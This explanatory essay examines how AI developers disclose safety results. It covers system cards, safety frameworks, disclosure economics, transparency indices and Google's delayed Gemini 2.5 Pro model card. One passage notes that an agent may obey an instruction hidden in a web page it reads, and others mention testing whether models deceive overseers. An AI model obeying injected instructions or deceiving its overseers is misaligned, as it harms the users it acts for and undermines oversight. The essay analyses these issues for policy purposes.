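# What makes AI developers report safety honestly: mandatory reporting, competition and public pressure

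## What a safety disclosure contains and why a developer might withhold it

A safety disclosure is a document in which an AI developer reports what dangerous things one of its models can do, how often the model's safeguards fail, and what has gone wrong in use. The companies that matter most here are frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, which train the most capable general-purpose models. They can test whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network, how often it refuses harmful requests, and whether it deceives its users. The facts that such tests can establish are the model's safety properties. The developer learns them first and decides most of what others learn about them.

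*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), requested by California's governor, found "systemic opacity in key areas" of the industry. It recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies publish information and outsiders get the means to check it. But a developer with bad results usually has something to lose by publishing them. A forcing function is anything that makes candour better for the developer than silence or a flattering account, and the history of safety disclosure in AI is largely one of finding out which forcing functions work.

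### What developers can report

The most familiar disclosure is the system card, which some developers call a model card. It reports the tests the developer ran on one model, the risks it found and the safeguards it added. The
 central tests are dangerous-capability evaluations, which check whether the model could help cause severe harm. A careful reader wants both pre-mitigation results, from the model without its safeguards (refusal training, filters, monitoring), and post-mitigation results, from the same model with them. The gap between the two can be large. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of company rules by the evaluation organisation METR, cites OpenAI's finding that its deep research model, before mitigation, was "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Someone who saw only the finished product's refusals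 would not know how much harm the model could help cause if those refusals failed.

Unlike a system card, a safety framework contains promises rather than findings. It sets out which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what the developer will do when a model has them. OpenAI's framework, for example, defines a "High" level of capability in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and the company promises not to deploy a model at that level until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. Twelve companies had published frameworks by December 2025. According to METR's comparison, nine gave conditions for halting deployment, eight gave conditions for halting development, and only seven committed to drawing out a model's full capabilities when testing it. All twelve reserved the right to revise the document. Readers can therefore hold a company to its own rules only until it changes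 them, and a framework by itself contains no information about any particular model.

Incident reports cover what happens after testing. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), written partly by Google DeepMind staff, proposes that developers report deaths and serious injuries, damage to critical infrastructure, cybersecurity incidents, and "near misses", which are harms that could have occurred but did not. Near misses are the hardest for outsiders to reconstruct. When the paper was written, the public AI Incident Database held more than 2,000 reports, but it covered only tangible harms from deployed systems. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws that require frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents", a category the laws define.

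A confidential report to a regulator can be the most detailed kind of disclosure. Kolt and colleagues propose that only government receive descriptions of current and upcoming training runs, including the computing power, the data and the reward functions (the rules that score a model's behaviour during training). Information about risks and mitigations would also go to independent experts and to any other developer that contributes its own. A regulator could then learn about a model months before the public does. But nobody else can check the report, and the scheme works only if the agency has the technical staff to understand what it receives and the security to keep it from leaking. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that governments would need to build much of that capacity.

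### No report, a late one, a selective one, a false one

A developer can fail its readers by publishing nothing, publishing only after people have begun to use the model, leaving out results that look bad, or publishing something false. These failures need different remedies, and some are much easier for readers to notice than others.

Anyone can see that a public model has no system card, but outsiders may not know that a model used only inside the company exists. Lateness is easy to measure if there is an agreed due date. Selective reporting is much harder to detect, since every sentence in the report may be true. If a company runs ten biology tests and publishes the results of seven, readers can't tell from the report that three are missing. To detect a false statement, someone has to rerun the test or speak up from inside the company, which is partly why Bommasani and colleagues recommend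 protection for whistleblowers and legal safe harbours for outside evaluators.

One common problem falls between selective reporting and false reporting. A developer can test a model half-heartedly, with poor prompts or without the tools a real attacker would use, and then accurately report a low score. That score misleads anyone who takes it for the upper limit of what the model can do, so the lack of a commitment to full testing in five of the twelve frameworks matters more than it might seem.

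### Why silence should give the developer away

Economists have long argued that sellers with good products will expose the rest by disclosing their quality. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument, known as unravelling, in 1981.

Suppose a single score from 0 to 1 captures how safe a model is, every score is equally likely, and buyers pay exactly the safety they expect to get. Each developer knows its own score, can publish it for free, and cannot fake it. If all developers kept quiet, buyers would expect the average and pay 0.5. A developer with a score of 0.9 would then lose 0.4 by staying silent, so it publishes, as does everyone else above 0.5. Buyers can now infer that the silent developers score below 0.5, so they cut their offer to 0.25. Everyone above 0.25 then publishes, and the offer halves again. After ten halvings it is below 0.001. Eventually,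 every developer except the worst has a reason to publish. Developers and buyers who can think this sequence through will reach the end of it immediately, without going through the rounds in real time.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved the general result for what he called a persuasion game. A salesman has several pieces of data about his product, any of which he may conceal but not misreport. The buyer knows what the salesman wants. In every equilibrium where the buyer responds sensibly to whatever report he receives, the salesman discloses everything relevant to the purchase. The buyer assumes that any missing item is as bad as it could be, so the salesman can do no better than full disclosure.

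If AI developers voluntarily disclosed all their safety information, there would be little need for laws about safety reporting. In *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, a survey of the theory and of the evidence from hospitals, schools and finance, Dranove and Jin (2010) note that compulsory disclosure would be costly and unnecessary if voluntary disclosure were complete. They also observe that it is incomplete in many real markets. For instance, restaurants did not usually show customers their hygiene reports until regulators compelled them to.

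### What a cost does, and what ignorance does

The simplest way to repair the argument is to assume that publishing has a cost, c. If every developer scoring below some t stays silent, buyers will pay the average of that group, t/2. A developer scoring exactly t must earn the same from publishing, t − c, as from staying silent, t/2, so t = 2c. With c = 0.2, the bottom 40 per cent of developers stay silent, and with c = 0.5, nobody publishes.

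The cost c includes only what a developer bears whether its results are good or bad, such as staff time, a delayed launch, or a trade secret given away in the explanation. It excludes the embarrassment of a bad score, because the lower price already reflects that. Dranove and Jin remark, from casual observation, that highly ranked hospitals advertise their rankings while average ones keep quiet, which resembles the predicted pattern. They also report a corollary from Boyan Jovanovic's 1982 work that where cost is the only reason for silence, forcing everyone to publish costs society more than it gains from the extra reports.

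The possibility that a developer has no results undermines disclosure more than the cost of publishing does. In Milgrom's main model, the buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". Milgrom suggested relaxing this assumption by making the amount of data the salesman holds uncertain, but did not explore the idea. Ronald Dye studied a problem of this kind in 1985. Suppose publishing is free again, but a developer has test results only with probability p, and buyers cannot tell a developer without results from one that is hiding them.

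Informed developers with scores below some t now stay silent. The silent group contains the untested, a share 1 − p of all developers with an average score of 1/2, and the concealers, a share p·t with an average of t/2. Buyers pay the average over the whole group, and a developer exactly at t must be indifferent between that payment and publishing:

[(1 − p)/2 + p·t²/2] / [(1 − p) + p·t] = t

Multiplying out gives p·t² + 2(1 − p)t − (1 − p) = 0. At p = 0.5 the solution is t ≈ 0.41, so about two in five developers with results conceal them, even though disclosure costs nothing and every buyer reasons perfectly. Roughly 71 per cent of developers are silent, and fewer than a third of those are concealing results. If testing is nearly universal, at p = 0.9, the threshold t falls to about 0.24. It reaches zero only when buyers are certain that everyone has tested.

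So developers that tested and disliked the result can hide among those that did not test. Buyers therefore undervalue the developers that did not test, at 0.41 when their true average is 0.5. For AI, the doubt is often about whether a developer ran a particular test. If a company publishes nothing about whether its model can deceive its overseers, outsiders cannot tell whether it found something bad or never looked.

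A law that requires developers to publish their test results also needs to require testing. Otherwise, in the example, it can make things worse by discouraging tests. Under voluntary disclosure, a developer has a reason to test because it can publish a good score and withhold a bad one. At p = 0.5, its expected price is about 0.59 if it tests and 0.41 if it does not. If the law compels developers to publish whatever results they hold, and nothing more, buyers can infer that a silent developer has not tested, and they pay 0.5. A developer that tests also gets 0.5 on average, so even a small cost of testing makes it prefer not to test. Dranove and Jin trace this point to work by Matthews and Postlewaite in 1985 and Shavell in 1994, and give the example of a drug company that limits its studies of side effects because it would have to disclose all the findings.

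### Whether people are sceptical enough

All of these calculations assume that readers treat silence with the right amount of suspicion. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this assumption in the laboratory. Participants played a simple game in which a sender could disclose or withhold private information, and a receiver then had to act on what the sender had or had not revealed. The experimenters also asked senders how they expected receivers to act, and asked receivers what they believed about the information that senders had withheld.

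Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, so unravelling was incomplete. Both sides' beliefs help to explain why. How much a sender withheld was closely related to how that sender expected receivers to act, and these expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what they had not been told. This result held "in the absence of repeated feedback", so receivers might become more sceptical if they keep finding out what senders withheld.

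The earlier example suggests how much this matters. Disclosure is again free and developers are fully informed, but a share n of buyers now take silence to mean an average product, worth 0.5, while the rest reason correctly. The disclosure threshold becomes t = n/(1 + n), so a third of developers stay silent if half of the buyers are naive, and a fifth stay silent if a quarter are.

A laboratory game differs greatly from the launch of an AI model. The people who read a model's safety disclosure include specialist researchers and corporate customers with lawyers, who are presumably more suspicious than a typical experimental subject. But they get little of the feedback that might teach them scepticism. When a company leaves out a test result, the public may never learn what it was, and by the time anyone could find out, the company may well have replaced the model.

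### Which conditions hold for AI models

Dranove and Jin list eight assumptions behind the basic unravelling result, and several look doubtful for AI. The set-up of the argument also assumes, separately from these eight, that readers can verify the seller's claims, which looks doubtful for AI too. For verification, Milgrom had in mind a product demonstration or truth-in-advertising laws. Anyone with access to a released model can check roughly how often it refuses harmful requests. But outsiders normally cannot check pre-mitigation results, because the developer does not release that version, and no outsider can confirm that a list of tests is complete.

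AI models differ in safety along several dimensions, contrary to the assumption that products differ along one well-defined dimension of quality. A model may be good at refusing to help with weapons and bad at being honest with its user. Companies also measure different things within the same field. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology depended on meaningful help to novices, relative to the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's depended on the additional expected harm from low- to medium-resourced actors, relative to a world without generative AI. If each company announces that its model is below its own threshold, their claims differ, and a reader cannot use them to rank the two models.

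Milgrom's second result concerns a buyer who can take in only a few of the salesman's many pieces of data. In one equilibrium, the salesman always reports the most favourable few, and the buyer concludes that everything left out is no better than the worst item shown. The buyer is not fooled, but learns much less than under full disclosure. Readers of a system card that runs to hundreds of pages, with dozens of tests to choose from, are in a similar position, except that they may not draw the buyer's conclusion about what was left out.

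Unravelling needs buyers who will pay for every improvement in quality, a condition that gets less attention than the others but seems the weakest for AI. Many of a frontier model's important safety properties protect people other than the buyer. A programmer who subscribes to a coding assistant gains almost nothing from its refusal to help a stranger attack a hospital's computers, and may find its refusals a nuisance. If customers pay little for such properties, a good safety score earns a developer little, and unravelling, which is supposed to start with the safest developer, never begins.

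All the companies in an industry can also have reason to withhold information. Dranove and Jin cite cigarette makers, who were all reluctant to disclose long-term harm, even though some cigarettes were less harmful than others, because disclosure would have reduced demand for every brand. They also mention that a seller with a good result today may fear having to publish a worse one later. An AI company that publishes a good score for one model will have to explain why if it leaves that score out for the next.

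### Good reasons for secrecy

Some withholding is justified. A detailed account of how testers got a model to assist with a pathogen would help someone who wanted to do the same. Descriptions of filters and monitoring can help attackers get around them, and details of how a company guards its model weights (the trained model's numerical parameters) can help someone steal them. Training methods and data are trade secrets that companies spend heavily on and competitors would like to get for free.

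Kolt and colleagues deal with this by sorting information according to who should receive it, with commercially sensitive material about development going only to government. They admit that some information is hard to sort. For example, a state-of-the-art technique for aligning a model with its developer's intentions is a safety measure that other companies ought to know about, but it also helps make the product good.

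If some companies withhold results because publishing them would be dangerous, a company that withholds them out of embarrassment can claim the same motive, just as a developer with bad results can pass for an untested one in Dye's model. Danger may justify leaving out the protocol of a biology test, and perhaps the exact score. It is much harder to see how it could justify hiding that the test took place, or whether the model crossed the threshold in the company's own framework. Confidential reporting also makes the claim harder to abuse, since a regulator that has seen the full results can say whether the public summary is fair.

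### Law, competition and public pressure

Mandatory reporting, competition and public pressure could each push a developer to report honestly, and the unravelling argument helps to show where each one acts. The law can require developers to run safety tests as well as report the results, set a deadline, and punish false statements. This brings their claims closer to being verifiable, as the argument requires. But mandatory reporting can also backfire, because firms that must report on one aspect of quality may invest in it and neglect the others. Dranove and Jin describe hospital report cards that may encourage hospitals to avoid the sickest patients.

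The original argument, at least in its popular form, relies on competition, with the best seller disclosing first to stand apart from the rest. The effect of competition is less certain with only a few large companies in the market. Oliver Board showed in 2008 that two rivals may both stay silent even when disclosure is free, because they have to compete harder on price once customers can see the difference in quality. Rivals can also test one another's products with expert staff, which customers cannot do.

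Journalists, researchers, legislators and a company's own employees bring a scepticism that ordinary buyers lack. They draw public attention to a company's silence, which makes staying silent more damaging to the company. The effect of this pressure depends on somebody noticing the omission and enough people caring, so it should work better against a missing or late report than against a selective one.

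In older industries, public pressure has often come before law. Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* and other exposés of meat packing and patent medicines preceded the American Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906, and the birth defects caused by thalidomide led to the drug law amendments of 1962. Dranove and Jin cite James Q. Wilson's explanation that such laws are otherwise hard to pass because disclosure benefits each of millions of consumers only slightly, while the costs fall on a few sellers who have strong reason to oppose them.

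## How much developers have published voluntarily

In July 2023, seven AI companies promised the White House, among other things, to publish reports on what their new models could do and how they had tested them for danger. No law required them to make this promise, and they faced no penalty for breaking it. The material that they and their competitors have published since then is the best available record of how much developers disclose voluntarily.

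### What companies promised

The first seven companies to join were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more, including IBM and Nvidia, joined in September 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024. All sixteen accepted essentially the same eight commitments, which included red-teaming (attacking their own models in tests to find out what harm they could do), protecting model weights and labelling AI-generated images. Only the sixth commitment required companies to publish anything. It called for reports on each model's capabilities, limitations and suitable uses, and on the company's safety evaluations, including tests for dangerous capabilities where publishing the results would be responsible.

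The commitments did not cover every model. The July version, quoted in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), applied to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier" and named GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of that frontier. If "current" meant July 2023, the promise covers nearly every major model since. If it meant the time of each release, a company can release a model slightly weaker than the best on the market and not have to report on it. The September version compared each new model with the same company's most advanced one, which leaves a similar gap.

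In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Nine of them had already signed at the White House. The newcomers included xAI, the French company Mistral, and Zhipu, a Chinese developer now called Z.ai. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025, and to tell the public how it was carrying the framework out. It could withhold details of how it was doing so if disclosing them would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit.

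### What the White House signatories could show

Wang and colleagues divided the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public proof that each company met each one. They accepted only material the companies had released by 31 December 2024. Two researchers scored every item separately, agreed on about three-quarters of them, and settled the rest with their co-authors. The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, with 13 per cent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, took the top six places.

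The 53 per cent is the share of promises for which the researchers found public evidence, not the share kept. A company that guards its model weights well but never describes how would get no credit for it. Companies that make no audio or images received full credit for labelling them, which helped raise the average for that commitment to 92 per cent. The paper is also inconsistent about Palantir's score for weight security. Palantir scores zero in the text, which makes the average 17 per cent, but gets full marks in the table of results, which makes it 23 per cent. The overall average hardly changes either way.

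The results for the sixth commitment are more informative because that commitment was a promise to publish. All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, but only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) received credit for reporting safety evaluations. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some signatories hardly develop models of their own, which excuses part of the gap, but Microsoft and Cohere do develop them and neither received credit.

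### More about capabilities than about risks

A broader survey of the industry shows the same imbalance. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products run. Its 100 yes-or-no indicators cover training data, computing power, the model itself and its use after release. The researchers asked 23 companies to report on their own practices. Seven did, and the researchers compiled the public record for six others. Each scored company could review and contest its draft score.

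Twelve of the thirteen companies published evaluations of their flagship model's capabilities. Only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested the model's risks before release and published the results at release, and only three published evidence of how well their safeguards worked. Wan and colleagues suggest that capability results help to sell a model, whereas risk results could expose the company to lawsuits. That fits the main weakness of the unravelling argument, which holds only if buyers will pay for safety. The two studies are not fully independent, because Klyman and Bommasani worked on both and the scoring methods are closely related.

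The five Frontier Model Forum members in the index finished in the middle, although unravelling predicts that leading companies like these would disclose more than the others. Wan and colleagues infer that these companies want to avoid a low ranking but gain little from a high one. IBM scored 95, the highest mark in the index's history, followed by Writer and AI21 Labs. All three sell mainly to other businesses, and none develops the most capable models. The other ten companies averaged about 30.

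The overall average was just under 41 in 2025, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of the first edition in 2023. The drop is probably real but smaller than it looks. Fifty-five of the 100 indicators were new, only nine were unchanged, and the researchers had made some stricter. Companies that submit their own reports tend to score higher, and only seven did so in 2025, down from fourteen in 2024. The 2025 edition also included xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek for the first time. But some companies did stop publishing information they had disclosed before. AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta's score fell by 29 points between the two editions, and OpenAI's fell by 14.

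Developers disclose even less about agents, which are products that use a model to carry out tasks on their own, such as browsing websites or running code. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), led by Leon Staufer at the University of Cambridge, covers 30 widely used agents. The researchers looked for 45 facts about each in public information and correspondence with developers, up to the end of 2025. In *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* (2026), the University of Cambridge reported that four of the 30 had their own system card: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 agents and no data from third-party testing for 23. The researchers judged that 13 agents operated at frontier levels of autonomy, and only four of those came with any safety evaluation of the agent itself.

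An agent without a card may still run on a model that has been tested, because most agents outside China use GPT, Claude or Gemini models, whose makers may have published reports on them. Staufer replies that safety also depends on the agent's tools, memory and planning, which tests of the model alone don't cover. For example, a model that refuses to write a phishing email may still obey an instruction hidden in a web page it is reading for a user. The index also leaves out smaller developers, since one of its criteria was a market valuation above a billion dollars.

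### Launches without a full report

An index that scores one flagship model per company can miss how the company handles its other models. OpenAI earned its point for risk reporting with o3, which it released with a system card on 16 April 2025. Two days earlier it had released GPT-4.1 without one, using the gap in the 2023 wording by arguing that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. OpenAI had also been late to publish a system card for deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports. Subscribers could use the tool from 2 February 2025, but the card, which warned about biological threats, appeared on 25 February.

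Other companies published less. Meta released the weights of Llama 4 in April 2025, so anyone could download and modify the model. Meta was not among the four companies that Wan and colleagues credited with publishing risk results at release, and it earned no points for its account of the model's safeguards. xAI earned no points for Grok 3 on either risks or safeguards. It began selling its next model, Grok 4, in July 2025 and published the model card about six weeks later. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose report also came late, drew the most public criticism.

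The *AI Safety Index* (2026) provides a broad comparison for these companies' 2026 models. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from AI, published it in July. Seven outside experts graded nine companies from A to F on 37 indicators in six areas, using public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and survey answers. One area, risk assessment, covers dangerous-capability evaluations, how hard the company tried to draw out the model's abilities, and outside testing. OpenAI received the highest grade in this area, a C+, with credit for a broader set of evaluations and more external testing. Meta received a D+ and xAI a D−. The institute complained that xAI had published no data on whether its models could automate AI research and had no procedure linking a dangerous result to a decision about release.

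These grades suggest that OpenAI's reporting was strong relative to its competitors' and that xAI's remained thin. But each grade combines six indicators, so it doesn't show whether a particular report was ready on launch day. A company's marks also depend on much besides disclosure, including its military work, whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence, and whether it answered the institute's survey. The reviewers chose their own weights, and their individual grades are confidential. Axios noted in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that several reviewers share the institute's strong concerns about advanced AI. Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the method penalises open-weight developers, whose customers add their own safety controls.

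### Chinese developers

The largest count so far covers only Chinese companies. SemiAnalysis, a California research firm, looked for published safety results for 857 models that nine Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found results that it could match to a specific model for 31 of them, or 3.6 per cent, The Indian Express reported in October 2026. Nine of those results were available at or before launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 models, and the other 13 presumably had disclosures too vague to count.

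In *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), Arab 48 explained that SemiAnalysis's scoring rule required a number or a substantive conclusion about, for example, harmful output, privacy or dangerous capabilities. A general statement that the company had trained or tested the model for safety did not count. A result for a main model also did not carry over to its other sizes and versions. If a company released one model in eight sizes and tested only the largest, the count would record one disclosure and seven failures to disclose. SemiAnalysis warned against ranking the nine companies by their percentages, because they name and divide their releases differently.

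It also gave no comparable figure for American developers, so the 3.6 per cent is not evidence that Chinese companies publish less. The same rule might also produce a low number if applied to every small and specialised model from Google or Meta. It is more telling that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public dangerous-capability tests covering cyberattacks, biology and loss of control. The other studies also suggest that Chinese developers publish less, but the pattern is not consistent within each country. In the transparency index, Alibaba scored zero on risks and DeepSeek 20 per cent, against 60 per cent for Anthropic and OpenAI. But Google and Meta also scored 20 per cent, and xAI and Mistral scored zero.

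Part of the explanation may be that Chinese law requires other things of developers. According to Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test*, the reviewers of the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 edition commended China's binding rules on content labelling and incident reporting, which they thought made Chinese companies more accountable than Western ones on some indicators. SemiAnalysis found that these rules mainly govern applications and their effects on users, and do not require developers to assess a model's dangerous capabilities or publish the results.

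Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments but seems to have done little about them at first. *The Chinese lab getting serious about AI safety* (Inferential Gap, 2026), a commentator's blog post, cites an accountability tracker that found no evidence of implementation in any of five key areas by the February 2025 deadline. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still urging Z.ai and Mistral, another Seoul signatory, to publish full safety frameworks. On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced that it would release its GLM-5.3 model in stages because of the model's hacking abilities, with outside security partners testing it before the weights became public. Z.ai also opened a public ledger of nearly 2,500 software vulnerabilities that it says the model found. It did not say whether it would test how the model behaves after someone removes its refusals, which is the obvious danger with open weights.

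### What a count cannot establish

In the transparency index, a company usually gets a point for publishing a result, whatever else it left out, so a selective report can score as well as a full one. Of the thirteen companies in the index, only IBM released the code and prompts that would let outsiders rerun its risk evaluations. Five named the outside parties they had contracted to evaluate risks. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, so reported capability scores may partly reflect memorised answers.

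A zero is just as ambiguous, because a developer can get one either by not testing a model or by hiding a bad result. Both SemiAnalysis and Wang et al. state that they measured what developers published, not what they tested. The Future of Life Institute tries to address this by asking companies directly, but Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not respond to its latest survey, and the answers from the other five are self-reported.

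The scores also go out of date quickly. The transparency index covered each company's flagship model as of May 2025 but was not published until December. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), also published in December, used evidence gathered up to 8 November, so it did not cover new models from Google DeepMind, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Whether low scores change behaviour

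Scoring does get companies to publish some information. Before the 2024 transparency index, developers made new information public on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators, and every company that had also appeared in the 2023 edition disclosed some. In 2025, average scores rose by almost ten points between the draft and the final version, as companies corrected the record or updated their disclosures. Wan and colleagues also credit their index with prompting new statements about how developers protect model weights. Eight of their thirteen companies now describe these measures, whereas Wang and colleagues had found no such statements from at least ten of the sixteen White House signatories. The two groups of companies differ, so the comparison is rough.

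These gains depend on companies agreeing to take part, and many have stopped. Of the 23 developers that Wan and colleagues approached in 2025, ten did not participate, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia. One company said it did not regard itself as an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. Anthropic and Mistral took part in 2024 but sent no report in 2025. A poor score evidently does not hurt a company enough to make it cooperate the following year.

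Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the institute's survey of companies was "already having an impact in internal discussions", and pointed to growing participation in it, though he has an obvious interest in believing so. The institute's own report gives another possible reason for the recent improvement in safety frameworks, which is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller versions as American and European legal deadlines approached. The institute's scrutiny may have helped, but its effect would be hard to separate from the law's.

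Developers have, however, backed away from the promises that would be hardest to keep. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached their danger limits. Some made pausing conditional on what competitors did. These companies hold the top four places in the index, so a comparatively good ranking did not stop them from weakening their pledges. The reviewers accused them of moving the goalposts, but the effect on their grades was small. Anthropic kept its C+ and Google DeepMind its C, while OpenAI slipped from C+ to C and Meta rose from D to D+.

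## Public pressure and Google's late safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, claiming that the model beat rivals on industry benchmarks by "meaningful margins". It published the first card 22 days later and results from dangerous-capability tests 12 days after that. Journalists, policy researchers and campaigners accused Google of breaking promises it had made at the White House and in Seoul. At the time, no law required Google to publish anything, so its critics could do little except embarrass it publicly.

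### From release to report

The complaints started within days. *Google breaks its promises*, an issue of the weekly AI newsletter Transformer, pointed out that Google's announcement did not mention safety. Google was advertising the model as state of the art, so it could hardly argue, as OpenAI soon would about GPT-4.1, that its White House promise did not cover the model. Transformer's larger worry was that without a model card, nobody outside Google could tell whether the company had run any safety evaluations.

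On 2 April, eight days after the release, a Google spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model beforehand and that a report was "forthcoming". The next day, according to TIME, Tulsee Doshi, head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the release was "experimental". She said Google wanted to put the model out in a limited way, collect feedback and improve it, and would publish a model card when it launched the production version. But a few days earlier Google had opened the model to all its free users, who number in the hundreds of millions.

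By 9 April, 15 days after the release, Google had still not published a model card. That day, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) set out the company's broken promises in Fortune. Google had also not told Nolan and Kahn whether the British or American government's AI safety institute had tested the model, although it had given earlier Gemini models to the British institute.

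Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) came out on 16 April. It was about seven pages long, and one page compared the model's scores in mathematics, coding and other subjects with those of its competitors. The safety results came from five automated tests, and Google gave each one only as a change from an older model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. For example, Google reported that violations of its text safety policies had fallen by 3.6 percentage points, but did not give the violation rate for either model. Google said it also tested for the dangers listed in its safety framework, but it gave no results and wrote that a report on dangerous capabilities was "coming soon".

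Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the card "meager". He suspected that Google had not finished its safety testing before the release and perhaps still hadn't. Or it might have finished and decided to hold the results until the model left its preview stage. Google told Kahn and Nolan (*Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, 2025) that any suggestion it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate", and promised a more detailed technical report once the whole model family was generally available.

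On 28 April, 34 days after the release, Google updated the card with a 17-page document that included dangerous-capability results. The technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), followed in late June, about three months after the public began using the model.

### What the first card left out

The missing results included a warning about the model's hacking ability. Google's framework defines critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards, and sets lower alert thresholds to give early notice. The 9 May edition of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) reports that the model had reached the alert threshold for one of the two cybersecurity levels. On a set of autonomous hacking challenges, the model solved 75 of the 76 easy ones, 10 of the 13 medium ones and 1 of the 13 hard ones. Google concluded that it had not reached any critical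 level, but wrote that models might do so "in the foreseeable future" and that the company was arranging to test more often and speed up its safeguards.

It is unclear whether Google knew this on 25 March. According to the card, tests of the previous generation, Gemini 2.0, had given Google confidence that 2.5 would stay below the critical levels. Google sets its alert thresholds low enough to assume that, if one model stays under them, no model built before the next round of tests will become dangerous. By this logic, Google could release 2.5 Pro before finishing the dangerous-capability tests on it, and its summary of the results doesn't give the test dates. In the first card, Google wrote that its evaluations took place "prior to release". The corresponding sentence in the May edition lacks those words, which may be ordinary editing.

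Some of the published figures changed too. For the same March model, the reported reduction in text violations rose from 3.6 points to 7, while the reduction in violations involving images fell from 4.2 points to 0.8. The reported improvement in safe instruction following fell from 12.6 to 4.3. Google said that it had improved its automated tests and that readers should not compare the new numbers directly with those in earlier cards. This explanation is reasonable, but outsiders could not check it.

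### The protest and the letter

PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, took up the case in Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters. PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest* (2025) describes a demonstration outside the company's London office as the group's biggest up to then. On 29 August, 157 days after Gemini 2.5 Pro's release, the group published *Dear Sir Demis* (2025), an open letter to Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis. Sixty British parliamentarians had signed it, including Des Browne, a former defence secretary.

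Google had published the overdue results by then, but the letter made three demands for the future, which *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) summarises. Google should count a model as deployed from the moment the public can use it, publish its safety evaluations on a set timetable, and say which government agencies and other outsiders tested each model and when. The first demand would stop Google from justifying a late report by calling a publicly available model "experimental".

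Google did not accept any of these demands in its reply. A spokesperson said that the company was fulfilling its commitments and that its models underwent "rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI", the government's AI Security Institute. Google also told TIME that it had shared the model with the institute only after 25 March, though many readers would assume from the spokesperson's statement that the institute had tested it before its public release. Google named three of its other outside testers, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis.

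### What Google had already planned

Google seems to have planned most of what it published. It had issued cards for earlier Gemini models, and it announced the dangerous-capability report in its first 2.5 Pro card, before Bankston complained that the results were missing. It published the June technical report at about the stage it had named in April. The experimental label also has a precedent. Google DeepMind's dated list, *Model cards*, has no card for Gemini 2.0 Pro, and a footnote gives that model's status as experimental only.

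The criticism probably affected the timing. Doshi had said the card would come with the production launch, which happened in June, but Google published one in mid-April, when it was still calling the model a preview. Google's statements about its plans date from after the criticism began, so they are weak evidence of what it would have done otherwise. If Google had kept 2.5 Pro experimental, as it did 2.0 Pro, it might never have published a card.

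The disclosures about outside testing are the clearest result of the pressure. In April, Google did not answer Fortune's question about government testing, and it did not name the testers in its 28 April document. It gave TIME the names and the awkward date when the parliamentarians' letter was about to be published.

Judging by the dates, Google has been more punctual with the cards for later models. Its list dates the Gemini 3 Pro card 18 November 2025, the day Google released the model. *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (Shao, 2026) gives 2 September 2026 as the release date of Gemini 3.8 Flash, and that model's card has the same date. The card dates for the first and last of the four Flash models, 19 May and 2 September, are also 106 days apart, so the first card probably came out at launch as well.

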